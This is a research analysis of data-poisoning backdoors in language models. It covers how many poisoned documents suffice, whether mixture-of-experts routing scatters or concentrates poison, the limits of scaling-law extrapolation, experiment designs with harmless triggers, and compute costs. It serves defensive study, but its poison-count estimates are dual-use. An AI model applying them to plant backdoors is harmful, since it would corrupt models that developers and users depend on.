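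Comparing sizes within the OLMo 2 family needs some care because the smaller models were trained on more tokens per parameter, as in Hu and colleagues' study. Ai2 trained the 7-billion-parameter model on 4 trillion tokens, the 13-billion one on 5 trillion and the 32-billion one on 6 trillion, which is about 570, 385 and 190 tokens per parameter. Researchers could match all three at 190 by resuming the smaller models from earlier checkpoints, at about 1.3 and 2.4 trillion tokens. The learning rates would then differ, because the smaller models would be in the middle of their schedules and the largest near the end of its own. It would be sensible to run the comparison twice, once with matched tokens per parameter and once with matched learning rates.

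*Apertus* describes a model more than twice as large, but resuming its training would be harder. Its developers used an optimizer called AdEMAMix, which keeps an additional, slower average of past corrections, so a missing optimizer state would take longer to rebuild. A team could train on clean text until the averages recover, then add the poison. It would also have to decide whether to keep the training method that prevents recitation, because that method might affect how the model learns a backdoor. By the usual formula, pretraining the 70-billion-parameter model took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, about a sixteenth of the 10^26 ceiling Anthropic gives for most of its 2026 models.

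## Mixture-of-experts models

The fixed-count finding comes entirely from runs on dense models. Most frontier models with published designs are mixtures of experts, and Matsuoka points out that they are also much larger than the models tested. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token of a poisoned document trains only some of the parameters, so a larger dense run would not show whether the finding applies to these models.

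### How the architecture works

A language model is a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which combines information from different positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. The feed-forward block holds a large share of the layer's parameters, according to Raschka, who writes explainers on model design. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the feed-forward block with many such blocks, called experts. A small component called the router scores every expert for each token, and only the few with the highest scores process that token.

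Li (2026), in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*, writes the result as

output = x + g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + ... + gₖEₖ(x),

where x is the model's internal representation of the token, E₁ to Eₖ are the k chosen experts, and the weights g₁ to gₖ add up to 1. The other experts learn nothing from that token. Many models also have shared experts, which process every token.

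*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion total parameters and 49 billion active ones. Each of its 61 layers has one shared expert and 384 routed experts, six of which process any given token. Based on the published dimensions, the six chosen experts in each layer together account for about 24 billion of the active parameters. The other 25 billion, mostly in the attention blocks and shared experts, are used for every token. *Kimi K3*, the model card of a more recent open model, lists 2.8 trillion total and 104 billion active parameters.

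Without some correction, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts, and the rest barely train. Developers can balance the load by adding a penalty for uneven use to the training objective, or by adding an adjustable bias to each expert's score. Kimi K3 uses such a bias when it selects 16 of its 896 routed experts, as *GC-MoE K3* (2026) explains. DeepSeek-V4 combines a bias with a slight penalty for imbalance within a sequence. If balancing works, each routed expert in DeepSeek-V4-Pro processes about 6/384, or 1/64, of the training tokens.

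According to ByteByteGo's *How Open-Weight Models Changed the AI Landscape*, every major open-weight model released at the frontier in 2025 and 2026 is a mixture-of-experts model. This source is a newsletter summary rather than a survey, but *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (Nakamura, Ishikawa et al., 2025) also calls the architecture standard in state-of-the-art systems. Dense models are still released at smaller sizes. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (El Abd, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a Google family that includes both types and has at most 31 billion parameters.

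### Scattered or concentrated poison

Suppose each of 250 poisoned documents contains a single-token trigger once. If the router chose experts effectively at random, each routed expert in a DeepSeek-V4-Pro layer would process the trigger about four times. If an expert had to process it 250 times before the backdoor worked, the attacker would need 64 times as many documents, or 16,000. The actual increase is probably much smaller, because the attention blocks and shared experts process every poisoned document regardless of routing. A behaviour as simple as producing gibberish might not need the routed experts at all.

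Routing could also concentrate the poison. If the trigger always reaches the same six experts in a layer, those experts process it all 250 times it appears, but they process only a sixty-fourth of the clean text that might overwrite what they learned from it. 250 documents of the length used in the 2025 study would make up 0.0000013% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 33 trillion training tokens. For an expert that processed all of that poison, the share would be 64 times higher, or 0.00008%, which is about half the poison rate that worked in the 13-billion-parameter dense model. The 0.00008% figure is an upper limit, because the rest of each document is varied text that would spread across many experts.

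DeepSeek-V4 guarantees some concentration because a fixed rule in its first three layers always sends a given token to the same experts, based only on the token's identity. In later layers, the choice of experts depends on context and on a router that is still being trained.

Routers seem to settle fairly early. In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded which expert scored highest for each of 16,384 ordinary tokens and checked how often it changed between checkpoints. A tenth of the way through training, about 60% of tokens kept the same top expert as at the previous checkpoint, and by the end more than 95% did. Small changes between checkpoints can add up, so agreement with the final model is a stricter test. In *OLMoE* (2024), up to about 80% of expert choices matched the final ones after 40% of pretraining. In *FLAME-MoE* (2025), most layers passed 70%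 agreement by the midpoint.

If the poison were spread evenly, 100 of the 250 documents would arrive in the first 40% of training, so the router could send a fair number of them to different experts before its routing settled. But these measurements cover ordinary text. A trigger that appears 250 times in trillions of tokens provides very little training signal, and its route could keep changing as the router adapts to other text. The route could also settle sooner than most if the poison itself trains the router. Nobody has published measurements that would show which happens.

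A stable route also doesn't guarantee that the chosen experts learn the backdoor faster. Jha and colleagues found that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, reduced overfitting to repeated text without making routing less stable. They suspect that what each expert learns matters more than the routing.

### Which parameter count is the model's size?

The evidence suggests that memorization depends on a mixture's total parameters rather than its active ones. Jha and colleagues trained dense models and mixtures with the same number of active parameters on a fixed number of tokens, and varied how often the data repeated. Dense models with 80 million parameters tolerated about eight repetitions, while mixtures with 80 million active parameters began to get worse at four. A dense model with 200 million parameters fell between two of those mixtures, with 158 million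 and 244 million total parameters, in how much it overfit. So a mixture seems to overfit about as much as a dense model with the same total number of parameters.

*Mixture of Parrots* (2024) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. According to the paper, the total parameters needed to memorize n items grow in proportion to n in both architectures, but in a mixture with enough experts, the active parameters need to grow only as the square root of n. Nakamura and colleagues likewise found that memorization improved as total parameters increased.

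However, the gibberish backdoor differs somewhat from overfitting or storing many facts, because it is a single rule and needs very little capacity. The number of exposures it requires may depend more on how much each exposure changes the model than on capacity, and each token directly trains only the active parameters. If so, a mixture should behave like a dense model of its active size. Even for ordinary performance, *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026) notes that studies disagree about the relative importance of total and active parameter counts.

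How far DeepSeek-V4-Pro is from the tested models depends on whether one counts total or active parameters. It trained on about 21 tokens per total parameter, almost exactly the ratio in the main 2025 runs. It trained on about 670 tokens per active parameter, far above the highest ratio in those runs, which was 40.

Jha and colleagues also found that mixing fresh web text with repeated academic papers reduced overfitting to the papers, but mixing it with repeated computer code didn't reduce overfitting to the code. They suggest that fresh text helps when it resembles the repeated material. This fits the argument that clean data weakens a backdoor only if the data is relevant to the backdoor, although Jha and colleagues repeated whole collections of text and planted no triggers.

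### What existing backdoor studies measure

In *Who Speaks for the Trigger?*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in three existing mixture-of-experts models: Switch Transformer, QwenMoE and DeepSeekMoE. Their attack often succeeded on more than 90% of triggered inputs and reached 100% in some tests. After they retrained part of Switch Transformer on clean data, the attack still worked on 68% to 93% of triggered inputs. They conclude that expert routing creates a vulnerability that dense models lack.

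The study shows that mixture-of-experts models can carry backdoors, but it provides little evidence about N*. The researchers started from trained models, and in most experiments half of the examples were poisoned. Their attacker also controls the training process, unlike someone who only publishes web pages. They varied the poison rate from 1% to 70% in one model, but the success rate followed no clear pattern. It was 65% at a poison rate of 1%, 48% at 20%, and 88% at 70%. Even 1% is about 6,000 times the rate that worked in the 13-billion-parameter dense model.

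*BadMoE* (2025) also trains on a mixture of clean and poisoned task examples, so it has the same limitation. As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have pretrained a mixture-of-experts model from scratch with several poison counts to find the threshold.

### A matched comparison

The missing experiment needs three models: a dense model with 600 million parameters, a mixture with the same number of active parameters, and a dense model with about as many parameters as the mixture has in total. In the mixture, 64 experts replace each feed-forward block. Each expert is a quarter as wide as the original block, and four of them process each token. If feed-forward blocks hold two thirds of the smaller dense model's parameters, the mixture has about 6.6 billion in total. *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (2025) reports on mixtures of nearly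 this shape, including one with about 6.5 billion total and 585 million active parameters, so the design is practical.

All three models would train on the same 132 billion tokens (20 per parameter for the larger dense model) in the same order, with the same poisoned documents in the same places. Suitable poison counts would be 100, 160, 250, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000. The counts have to go well above 250 because each expert processes a sixteenth of the tokens, so the threshold could be up to 16 times higher if the poison is completely scattered across experts. Each count would need the same set of seeds in all three models, and preferably several triggers per run, since a single trigger might happen to be routed unusually consistently.

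The learning rate can also shift the threshold, so researchers could train all three models at one rate, then repeat a few runs at each model's best rate.

| Hypothesis | Threshold in the mixture | What the routing records should show |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters count as size | Same as the 600-million-parameter dense model | No consistent link between routing and attack success |
| Total parameters count as size | Same as the 6.6-billion-parameter dense model | No consistent link between routing and attack success |
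| Routing concentrates the poison | Below both dense models | The trigger keeps reaching the same experts, and disabling them removes the backdoor |
| Routing scatters the poison | Above both dense models, by up to 16 times | The trigger's experts keep changing, and runs with more changes need more poison |
| Attention and shared parameters carry the backdoor | Close to the 600-million-parameter dense model | Disabling any single expert has little effect |

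The first two rows give different predictions only if the two dense models have different thresholds. Their thresholds for the gibberish backdoor may not differ, since the 2025 runs found thresholds in the same range at every size. Souly and colleagues also found that the backdoor appeared at similar stages of training across sizes, so its timing may not distinguish the two hypotheses either. The experiment should therefore include a second harmless behaviour that the two dense models learn at clearly different poison counts. If no such behaviour is found, which parameters to count matters less, and any remaining difference in the mixture model suggests an effect of routing.

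Researchers should save the chosen experts and their scores for every poisoned token, in every layer, each time the token appears in training. This takes little storage, since 250 documents of 1,680 tokens produce 47 million expert choices in a model with 28 layers. At each checkpoint, researchers should also run a fixed set of prompts with the trigger, with an equally rare string that never appears in the poison, and with neither. Comparing the results for the two rare strings would separate the effect of the poison from how routers treat unfamiliar text in general.

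Researchers should also reuse Jha and colleagues' other measurements, which recorded how evenly the experts shared the load and which pairs of experts processed the same token. Jha and colleagues also disabled one expert at a time and measured the rise in prediction error. A backdoor study would measure the backdoor's strength instead. Since a backdoor may occupy several experts at once, researchers should also disable groups of experts and compare the effect with that of disabling randomly chosen groups of the same size.

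All of this would show only a correlation between routing and attack success. A more direct test would train a second mixture-of-experts model that chooses experts by token identity in every layer, as DeepSeek-V4 does in its first three. The trigger's route would then be fixed from the first batch. If this model learned the backdoor from fewer documents than the one with a learned router, and the two otherwise predicted text about equally well, changes in routing during training would be a likely cause of the difference.

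A cheaper version with larger models may already be possible. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a family that includes a mixture-of-experts model and two dense models, one roughly matching its total parameter count and the other its active count. Excluding the parameters that convert between tokens and internal representations, the mixture has 36.2 billion parameters in total and 4.7 billion active, and the dense models have 32.2 billion and 3.8 billion. The developers trained all three on the same 22 trillion tokens and released the data, code and checkpoints from every stage.

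Researchers could resume pretraining from these checkpoints with poison mixed in. The developers kept the learning rate constant until the end of pretraining, which avoids the problem of the OLMo 2 models' learning rates differing at matched points. But the mixture-of-experts model also routes part of its attention blocks through experts and uses a different attention gate from the dense models, so a difference in thresholds might not come from the feed-forward experts. Unless researchers used very early checkpoints, the resumed runs would start after the routers had largely settled. Such runs could test whether a settled router concentrates a new trigger, but could not measure how much poison is lost while the router is still learning.

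## Fitting a curve across model sizes, and the limits of extrapolating it

Researchers can't train poisoned models at every size up to the frontier, so an estimate for frontier models will probably come from a curve fitted to smaller ones. The usual choice is a power law, in which multiplying one quantity by a given factor always multiplies another by a fixed factor. For the threshold count, the simplest version is

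N* = k × P^(−a) × D^b,

where P is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and k is a constant. The exponent a measures how much less poison a larger model needs when the amount of data stays the same. The exponent b measures how much more poison a model of fixed size needs when the data grows. If b is 0, clean text doesn't dilute the poison at all. If b is 1, the threshold for a given model grows in proportion to its data.

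### Two exponents and one line of data

In the main 2025 runs, D was always about 20 × P. Replacing P with D/20 gives

N* = k × 20^a × D^(b − a).

Along this line, only the difference b − a affects how N* changes. The threshold is flat if both exponents are 0. It is also flat if both are 0.3 or 0.9, because faster learning in larger models then exactly offsets the dilution. Using more seeds or larger models wouldn't help tell these cases apart, as long as every model had 20 tokens per parameter.

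The cases predict different values of N* when a developer uses a different ratio of tokens to parameters, r. If a and b are equal, the formula reduces to N* = k × r^b. A tenfold rise in r then multiplies N* by 10^0.3, or about 2, if both exponents are 0.3, but leaves N* unchanged if both are 0.

Ordinary scaling laws, which predict a model's loss, have a milder form of this problem. The Chinchilla formula adds a term for size to a term for data:

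loss = E + A/P^α + B/D^β.

Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, prove that runs at a single tokens-per-parameter ratio can barely separate A from B when α and β are close. The published values of α and β are about 0.34 and 0.28, and the small gap between them still gives a little information. The formula for N* multiplies its two terms, so runs at a fixed ratio can't separate their effects at all.

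Kricheli and colleagues also trained about 1,900 small models, with 5 to 77 million parameters. In 97.3% of comparisons, curves fitted to runs that varied size and data independently predicted unseen models better than curves fitted to runs at 12 fixed ratios of data to size. They then derived a test of whether a planned set of ratios is spread widely enough, and 13 of the 24 published designs they checked failed it.

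Souly and colleagues used ratios of 10, 20 and 40. With a data exponent of 0.28, those ratios have about a third of the spread the test requires, while ratios of 10 and 85 would have just enough. This is only a rough guide, because the test concerns loss and assumes that every model size appears at every ratio, but in 2025 not every size did.

Hu and colleagues found that larger models were more susceptible at a fixed amount of data, which is some evidence that a is above zero, though they used a different backdoor and saw this only after post-training. If the same held for the gibberish backdoor, b would also have to be above zero; otherwise the threshold would have fallen clearly as the models grew.

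### What the 100-to-250 bracket allows

At every size, 100 documents failed and 250 succeeded. The steepest rise that fits these results has a threshold just above 100 in the smallest model and 250 in the largest, which had 21.7 times as much training data. The slope is then

b − a = ln 2.5 / ln 21.7 ≈ 0.30.

At 26 trillion tokens, 100 times the largest model's training data, this slope gives a threshold of just under 1,000 documents. The steepest permitted fall, from 250 to just above 100, gives about 25. Both estimates assume that the power law holds over the whole range, and that assumption probably matters more to a defender than the difference between them.

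The limits on b alone are looser. At a fixed model size, the amount of data varied only fourfold, so b could be as high as ln 2.5 / ln 4, or about 0.66. At that limit, the 600-million-parameter model's threshold would rise from 100 to 250 as its data went from half to double the usual amount. The 2-billion-parameter model's threshold would have to rise in the same way, so a would also have to be 0.66. The table shows how N* would then vary with tokens per parameter, relative to its value at 20 tokens per parameter.

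| Tokens per parameter | Example | a = b = 0 | a = b = 0.3 | a = b = 0.66 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Nesov's guess for Claude Opus 4 | 1 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| 190 | OLMo 2 32B | 1 | 2.0 | 4.4 |
| 570 | OLMo 2 7B | 1 | 2.7 | 9.2 |

All three columns fit the pass-or-fail results of the 2025 runs, but they differ by a factor of nine for a model with as much data per parameter as OLMo 2 7B.

The bracket is also uncertain because it rests on only three seeds. At 95% confidence, three successes in three runs are consistent with a true failure rate of up to 63%, and three failures at 100 documents are consistent with a true success rate of up to 63%. Showing that an attack fails less than 10% of the time, at the same confidence level, would require 29 successes in a row.

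No average result came close to the cut-off. This is somewhat reassuring, because a threshold that varied a lot between seeds would probably have produced some results in between.

### What the learning curves add

The learning curves can narrow these bounds if we assume that N* changes with scale in the same way as the number of poisoned documents a model has seen when the backdoor appears. That number was 150 to 250 in the smallest model and 100 to 125 in the largest. Under that assumption, b − a is between −0.30 and −0.06, so the threshold doesn't grow with model size.

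However, the result depends heavily on the smallest model. Without it, the comparison is between a 2-billion-parameter model, which takes 100 to 200 documents to backdoor, and a 13-billion-parameter model, which takes 100 to 125 and is trained on 6.5 times as much data. The slope could then be as high as 0.12, which would mean about 430 documents at 26 trillion tokens. With only the two largest models, it could be as high as 0.36, because they are so close in size.

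The curves also limit b. Doubling the clean text between poisoned documents barely changed how many of them the 13-billion-parameter model saw before the backdoor appeared. Suppose that number rose by at most 25%. The required count then grows no faster than the gap between documents raised to the power 0.32. The gap is D/N*, so

N* ∝ (D/N*)^0.32, which gives N* ∝ D^0.24.

These are rough readings from charts, so the rise could be 50%, which would give D^0.37. Both exponents are well below 0.66. The learning rate may affect this comparison, because the backdoor appeared much earlier in the runs with 500 documents than in those with 250.

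*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024) found that including intermediate checkpoints greatly improves the fit for ordinary loss, and that researchers can generally estimate a model's final loss from about a third of the way through training. A backdoor forms too suddenly to be predicted this early. A third of the way through the runs with 250 poisoned documents, none of the models had a working backdoor yet.

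### The equations fitted in 2025

Souly and colleagues fitted equations of their own, using a method called symbolic regression. Instead of choosing a formula and estimating its constants, they had a program search through many formulas built from addition, multiplication, division, powers and logarithms. The program varied and recombined the more promising ones, and the researchers kept the simplest that met their criteria, which included an average error below one percentage point. With n for the number of examples in the dataset and β for the amount of poison, the results were:

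| Experiment | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 | 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β) |
| Fine-tuning GPT-3.5-turbo | (2/n)^(0.9^β) |
| Resumed pretraining of Pythia | 0.0047^(0.37^β) |

The statement that attack success in pretraining shows no dependence on dataset size is based on the Pythia equation, which doesn't contain n. But that equation comes from the resumed runs, not from the 72 models trained from scratch. Its constants also make sense only if β counts fully poisoned batches of 1,024 sequences. It gives 90% success at β = 4, and the Pythia checkpoints learned the backdoor after about four such batches. Those batches had no clean text between them, so the equation can't show whether clean text dilutes the poison.

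The two fine-tuning equations do depend on n, but very weakly. Setting the GPT-3.5 equation to 80% success and solving for β gives

β = ln(ln(n/2) / ln 1.25) / ln(1/0.9).

The formula gives about 32 poisoned examples for a dataset of 1,000 examples and about 37 for one of 100,000. Because it takes the logarithm of the dataset size n twice, a dataset of 10 billion examples would need only 44.

The observed threshold was higher, between 50 and 90 examples. At 40, the equation predicts a rate of 85% to 91%, depending on the dataset's size, but the observed rate was below 80%. So the equation misses the threshold by at least 13 examples, but it predicts that a hundredfold increase in data changes the threshold by only 5. It isn't accurate enough near the threshold to show how the threshold depends on data.

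The equation probably misses by so much, despite an average error of 0.8 percentage points, because most of the tested doses were either too small to work or far more than enough. An equation can match those results closely and still be wrong about the narrow range of doses in which success rises, the only range that matters for N*.

The double logarithm may also be partly an artifact of the formula. With no poison, the GPT-3.5 equation gives a success rate of 2/n, which is 0.2% for 1,000 examples and 0.002% for 100,000. n enters the equation through this zero-poison rate, even though no experiment of this size could distinguish 0.2% from 0.002%. The Llama equation has a different flaw. Its predicted success rate can never exceed 86%, but one of the fine-tuned Llama models complied with 96% of the triggered harmful requests.

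Souly and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They write that many functions behave alike within the range they studied, and that adding or removing some data, or allowing different mathematical operations, could produce a different equation. The equations summarize those experiments reasonably well, but they are not a sound basis for predicting a threshold at 18 trillion tokens.

### How extrapolated curves have failed

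Developers use scaling laws to plan expensive training runs, and one of the best-known failures of these laws concerned how training data should grow with model size. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues concluded that data should grow more slowly than model size, in proportion to P^0.74, where P is the number of parameters. Two years later, the Chinchilla researchers found that the two should grow about equally. Under the earlier rule, a developer with 5,000 times more compute should use 134 times the parameters and 37 times the data. Under the later one, the developer should use about 71 times as much of each.

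*(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) reviews later studies that attributed the disagreement to details such as the learning-rate schedule and which parameters the researchers counted. This is a reason to doubt extrapolations of N*, since the learning rate strongly affects how much poison it takes to backdoor a model.

Li and colleagues also surveyed 51 papers on scaling. Most did not report meaningful validation of their fitted law, and the field has no consensus on how far a law can be extrapolated. When Li and colleagues refitted existing data without the largest models, the predictions shifted considerably. The optimal ratio at high compute came out below 18 tokens per parameter when they included only ratios below 18, and above 22 when they included only ratios above 22. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) similarly reports that the fitted constants nearly always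 depended on the range of data included.

Even with the same data and formula, extrapolations may differ. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) searched for curves that fit four published sets of training runs at least as well as the standard method's curve. At 300 times the largest training compute, those curves gave estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss that differed by a factor of 14 to 146. This was partly because the standard method had not found the best fit. But in an artificial example, the estimates from two curves within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of 75. Mlodozeniec and Frei recommend reporting the whole range of predictions from curves that fit nearly as well as the best.

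Extrapolating N* is harder than extrapolating loss in most respects. The gap between the largest poisoned model and Anthropic's ceiling of 10^26 operations is about 5,000-fold, rather than 300-fold. Researchers can also measure loss very precisely, whereas the 2025 runs only narrow each threshold to a 2.5-fold range.

The power law may also be the wrong formula. *Skaling* (2026) tested several laws on 112 held-out, high-compute runs. A law that lets model size and data interact had an average error of 0.6%, about a quarter of the Chinchilla formula's, and the Chinchilla formula did worst near the optimal ratio of data to parameters. Like the Chinchilla formula, the formula for N* leaves out this interaction, since it assumes that clean data dilutes poison equally at every model size. If larger models forget more slowly, as Bordt and colleagues found, b may well shrink as models grow.

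The exponents also need not stay constant during training. Halder and colleagues proposed a theory of poison's general damage to a model in which the exponent starts at about 1, then gradually falls during training in smaller models and rises in larger ones. They also warn that their power law might not hold at very low poison rates, the rates that matter for backdoors.

### Breaks beyond the data

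The most serious risk is that the curve changes direction somewhere above the largest model tested. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) proposed a formula made of several power laws joined by smooth or sharp bends, called breaks. On a set of language tasks, it extrapolated better than four simpler formulas in 75% of cases.

A fitted curve can't predict a sharp break from data that lies well before it. Caballero and colleagues trained small models to add four-digit numbers, and performance began to improve much faster once the training set reached about 415 examples. They could predict the rest of the curve only when the fit included training sets of at least 720 examples, even though each point was an average over more than 1,000 seeds. In a noiseless simulation, they still needed data up to about 415 examples.

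A break in N* could easily arise if the trigger sometimes occurs in ordinary text. Suppose it occurs once per 100 billion tokens, and each clean occurrence cancels the effect of one poisoned document. At 260 billion tokens the threshold would rise from, say, 250 to about 253, too small a change to detect in an experiment. At 26 trillion tokens it would be about 510, and from then on it would grow almost in proportion to the data. The one-for-one cancellation is invented, but the example shows how a curve can be flat throughout the tested range for reasons that stop applying at larger scales.

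Extrapolation can also succeed well beyond the fitted range. Marin, an open project that trains language models, fitted a scaling law to a family of models called Delphi and published a forecast before training the largest one, which has 25 billion parameters and took 10^23 operations to train. According to FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, the forecast came within 0.2% of the final loss and used 300 times less compute than the final training run. However, loss falls so slowly at this scale that a small error in loss can correspond to a large error in compute. Loss is also an average over many predictions, so it changes much more smoothly with scale than the point at which a single behaviour appears.

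### Designing a fit that can support a forecast

To estimate a and b separately, researchers need some comparisons that change only P and others that change only D. They should train models of at least three sizes on several amounts of data each, and repeat the same amounts at more than one size. Adding a second ratio only at the smallest size would not be enough, because b could differ in larger models. Going from 5 to 320 tokens per parameter would cover a 64-fold range of data at a fixed size. If the threshold stayed within the current bracket of 100 to 250, that range would limit b to 0.22, compared with 0.66 now.

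More closely spaced poison counts would help even more. If the two ends of a bracket differ by a factor q and the data covers a range R, extrapolating by a further factor M can multiply the threshold by up to

q^(ln M / ln R).

The table applies this to runs with 20 tokens per parameter, assuming the threshold falls in the same bracket at every size.

| Counts that failed and succeeded | Range of training data | Steepest slope | Highest N* at 26 trillion tokens |
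|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 250 | 12 to 260 billion tokens | 0.30 | 990 |
| 200 and 250 | 12 to 260 billion tokens | 0.07 | 350 |
| 100 and 250 | 12 billion to 2.6 trillion tokens | 0.17 | 370 |

Narrowing the bracket at existing model sizes improves the forecast about as much as adding a model with ten times the parameters and training data of the largest 2025 run, which would take 100 times the compute. But only the larger model could reveal a break in the trend between 260 billion and 2.6 trillion tokens.

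Closely spaced counts also make better use of seeds. Thirty runs spread over six counts show where success goes from rare to common, and a single curve can be fitted to all of them. Thirty runs at 250 documents would estimate the success rate at that count precisely but would barely narrow down N*.

Researchers can choose each poison count after seeing the earlier results. *Spend Less, Fit Better* (2026) fits scaling laws this way, choosing each new run for the largest expected improvement in the prediction for a large target model, relative to the run's cost. It reached accurate predictions with a small fraction of the usual budget. For poison counts, a simple version would start at 160, roughly the midpoint of 100 and 250 on a logarithmic scale. If 160 works, the next count would be 125, and if it fails, 200. These two tests would narrow the range as much as testing 125, 160 and 200 would,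 although a few unlucky seeds could send the search in the wrong direction.

With so many defensible choices of formula, data range and cut-off, researchers could find a curve to match almost any result after the fact, so they should register a prediction before the largest run begins. Marin has done this for a mixture-of-experts model too. The team published a predicted loss of 2.252 before launching a model with 129 billion total and 16 billion active parameters, and the final loss was lower (Liang, 2026, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*). In a poisoning study, a threshold below the forecast would be bad news, because it would mean the attack is easier than results from the smaller models suggested.

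A registered prediction is only useful if the result could contradict it. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the 2025 bracket is consistent with any threshold from about 60 to 410 documents, so almost any plausible outcome would count as a success. If earlier runs had narrowed the bracket to between 200 and 250 documents at every size, the forecast would be about 180 to 280. If 350 documents then failed to produce a backdoor, that would be strong evidence of a break in the trend or a mistake in the formula.

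The registration should state:

- which runs enter the fit, and which formulas the researchers will compare;
- the cut-off for a successful attack, the number of seeds and the rule for choosing the next poison count;
- the range of thresholds predicted by every curve that fits nearly as well as the best one;
- the result that would lead the researchers to reject a constant threshold.

Researchers could first test the procedure on smaller models by fitting the curve to results from models with 600 million and 2 billion parameters, then registering a forecast before new runs at 7 billion. If that forecast failed, there would be little point in using the same method to predict a threshold at 70 billion.

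## Designing and paying for a run beyond 13 billion parameters

Training one model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens would cost about $1.1 million at late-2026 chip rental prices. Testing three poison counts with three seeds each, as Souly and colleagues did at every size, would cost about $10 million. Researchers can avoid most of that expense by planting many harmless backdoors in a single model and by first using small models to find out whether the large run is worth paying for.

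### What a run costs

The usual formula for the number of operations is 6 × parameters × tokens. To turn this into a price, suppose the team rents Nvidia H100 chips and gets 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second from each, or 1.44 × 10^18 per hour. This rate is about 40% of the chip's rated maximum, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other.

The Hubble models provide a check on this assumption. Wei and colleagues used 7,620 chip-hours on older A100s to train an 8-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens. Each chip therefore averaged about 1.75 × 10^14 operations per second, or 56% of the A100's maximum. The run used only 64 chips, and larger clusters usually lose more time to communication, so 40% seems reasonable for a bigger run.

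An index of completed H100 rentals stood at $2.74 per chip-hour in mid-October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The median advertised price was $3.53, which would raise every cost in the table by 29%.

| Parameters and tokens | Chip-hours | One run | Three counts × three seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion on 260 billion | 14,000 | $39,000 | $350,000 |
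| 70 billion on 1.4 trillion | 410,000 | $1.1 million | $10 million |
| 400 billion on 8 trillion | 13 million | $37 million | $330 million |

By the same method, all 72 models in the 2025 study would take about 174,000 chip-hours, or about $480,000. Nine models with 70 billion parameters each would cost about 21 times as much.

SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the price of one-year H100 rental contracts rose from $1.70 per hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. More recent reports conflict. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus of chips, but EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports that H100 prices rose in the last week of November. The same article puts the newer B200 at $9.52 per hour. The H100 is probably the better choice here, because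 a B200 would have to do about 3.5 times as much work to justify that price.

Finding enough chips for a short time may be harder than paying for them. The 70-billion-parameter run would take 17 days on 1,024 chips and nearly nine months on 64. When SemiAnalysis looked for clusters of just 64 chips in early 2026, half of the providers it asked had sold out, and most large providers preferred contracts of at least a year. A team that wants 1,024 chips for three weeks may have to pay well above the index price or borrow them.

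The table also leaves out staff, storage, trial runs and crashes. Adding 30% for these would be a sensible minimum.

### Many backdoors in one run

Most of the nine runs are unnecessary if one model can carry many backdoors, each with its own trigger and poison count. Wei and colleagues similarly used a single Hubble run to measure how memorization varied among texts inserted 0 to 256 times.

For backdoors, each trigger would lead to a harmless output of its own, such as a particular language, topic or format. A workable plan has 108 triggers:

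- 12 triggers at each of eight counts: 0, 60, 100, 125, 160, 200, 250 and 400 documents;
- 4 triggers at each of three higher counts: 800, 1,600 and 3,200 documents.

The document counts are closest together between 100 and 250, where the 2025 results put the threshold for the gibberish backdoor. The high counts need fewer triggers because nearly all of them should work. For the same reason, Wei and colleagues gave 256 copies to only about a tenth as many texts as they gave a single copy. One of the triggers with 250 documents should be trained to produce gibberish, so that the result can be compared directly with the earlier models.

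At 1,680 tokens per document, the whole set contains about 64 million tokens. The Hubble insertions totaled 80 million tokens, and Wei and colleagues found no loss of general ability in the models trained on them. Bordt and Pawelczyk changed a much larger share of their data, 1.8% of all tokens, and their 1.5-billion-parameter model answered 55.15% of 10,000 unrelated test questions correctly. A matching model trained without the experiments scored 55.51%, a difference small enough to be chance.

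Some details of the Hubble procedure are worth copying. Wei and colleagues inserted each text between two existing documents, never split it across training sequences, and put at most one inserted text in any sequence. They also searched the clean data for matches and removed 7,540 documents, because a text assigned zero copies is a valid control only if it never appears in the training data. Researchers planting backdoors would need to run the same search for every trigger.

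### Checking that the backdoors don't affect each other

The plan works only if each backdoor behaves as it would alone. Bordt and Pawelczyk call an experiment independent of the others if its results have the same distribution no matter which other experiments share the run.

Before the main run, they tested whether the experiments affected one another. Starting from a partly trained model, they trained briefly with one experiment's data making up about 1% of the text, then measured the outcomes of every experiment. They repeated this for each experiment to build a grid showing how much training on one changed the result of another. They checked the method on standard benchmarks, where they expected overlap, and found that training on the answers to one science test raised accuracy on a harder version of the test by 6.2 percentage points. They found no such effects among their own ten experiments.

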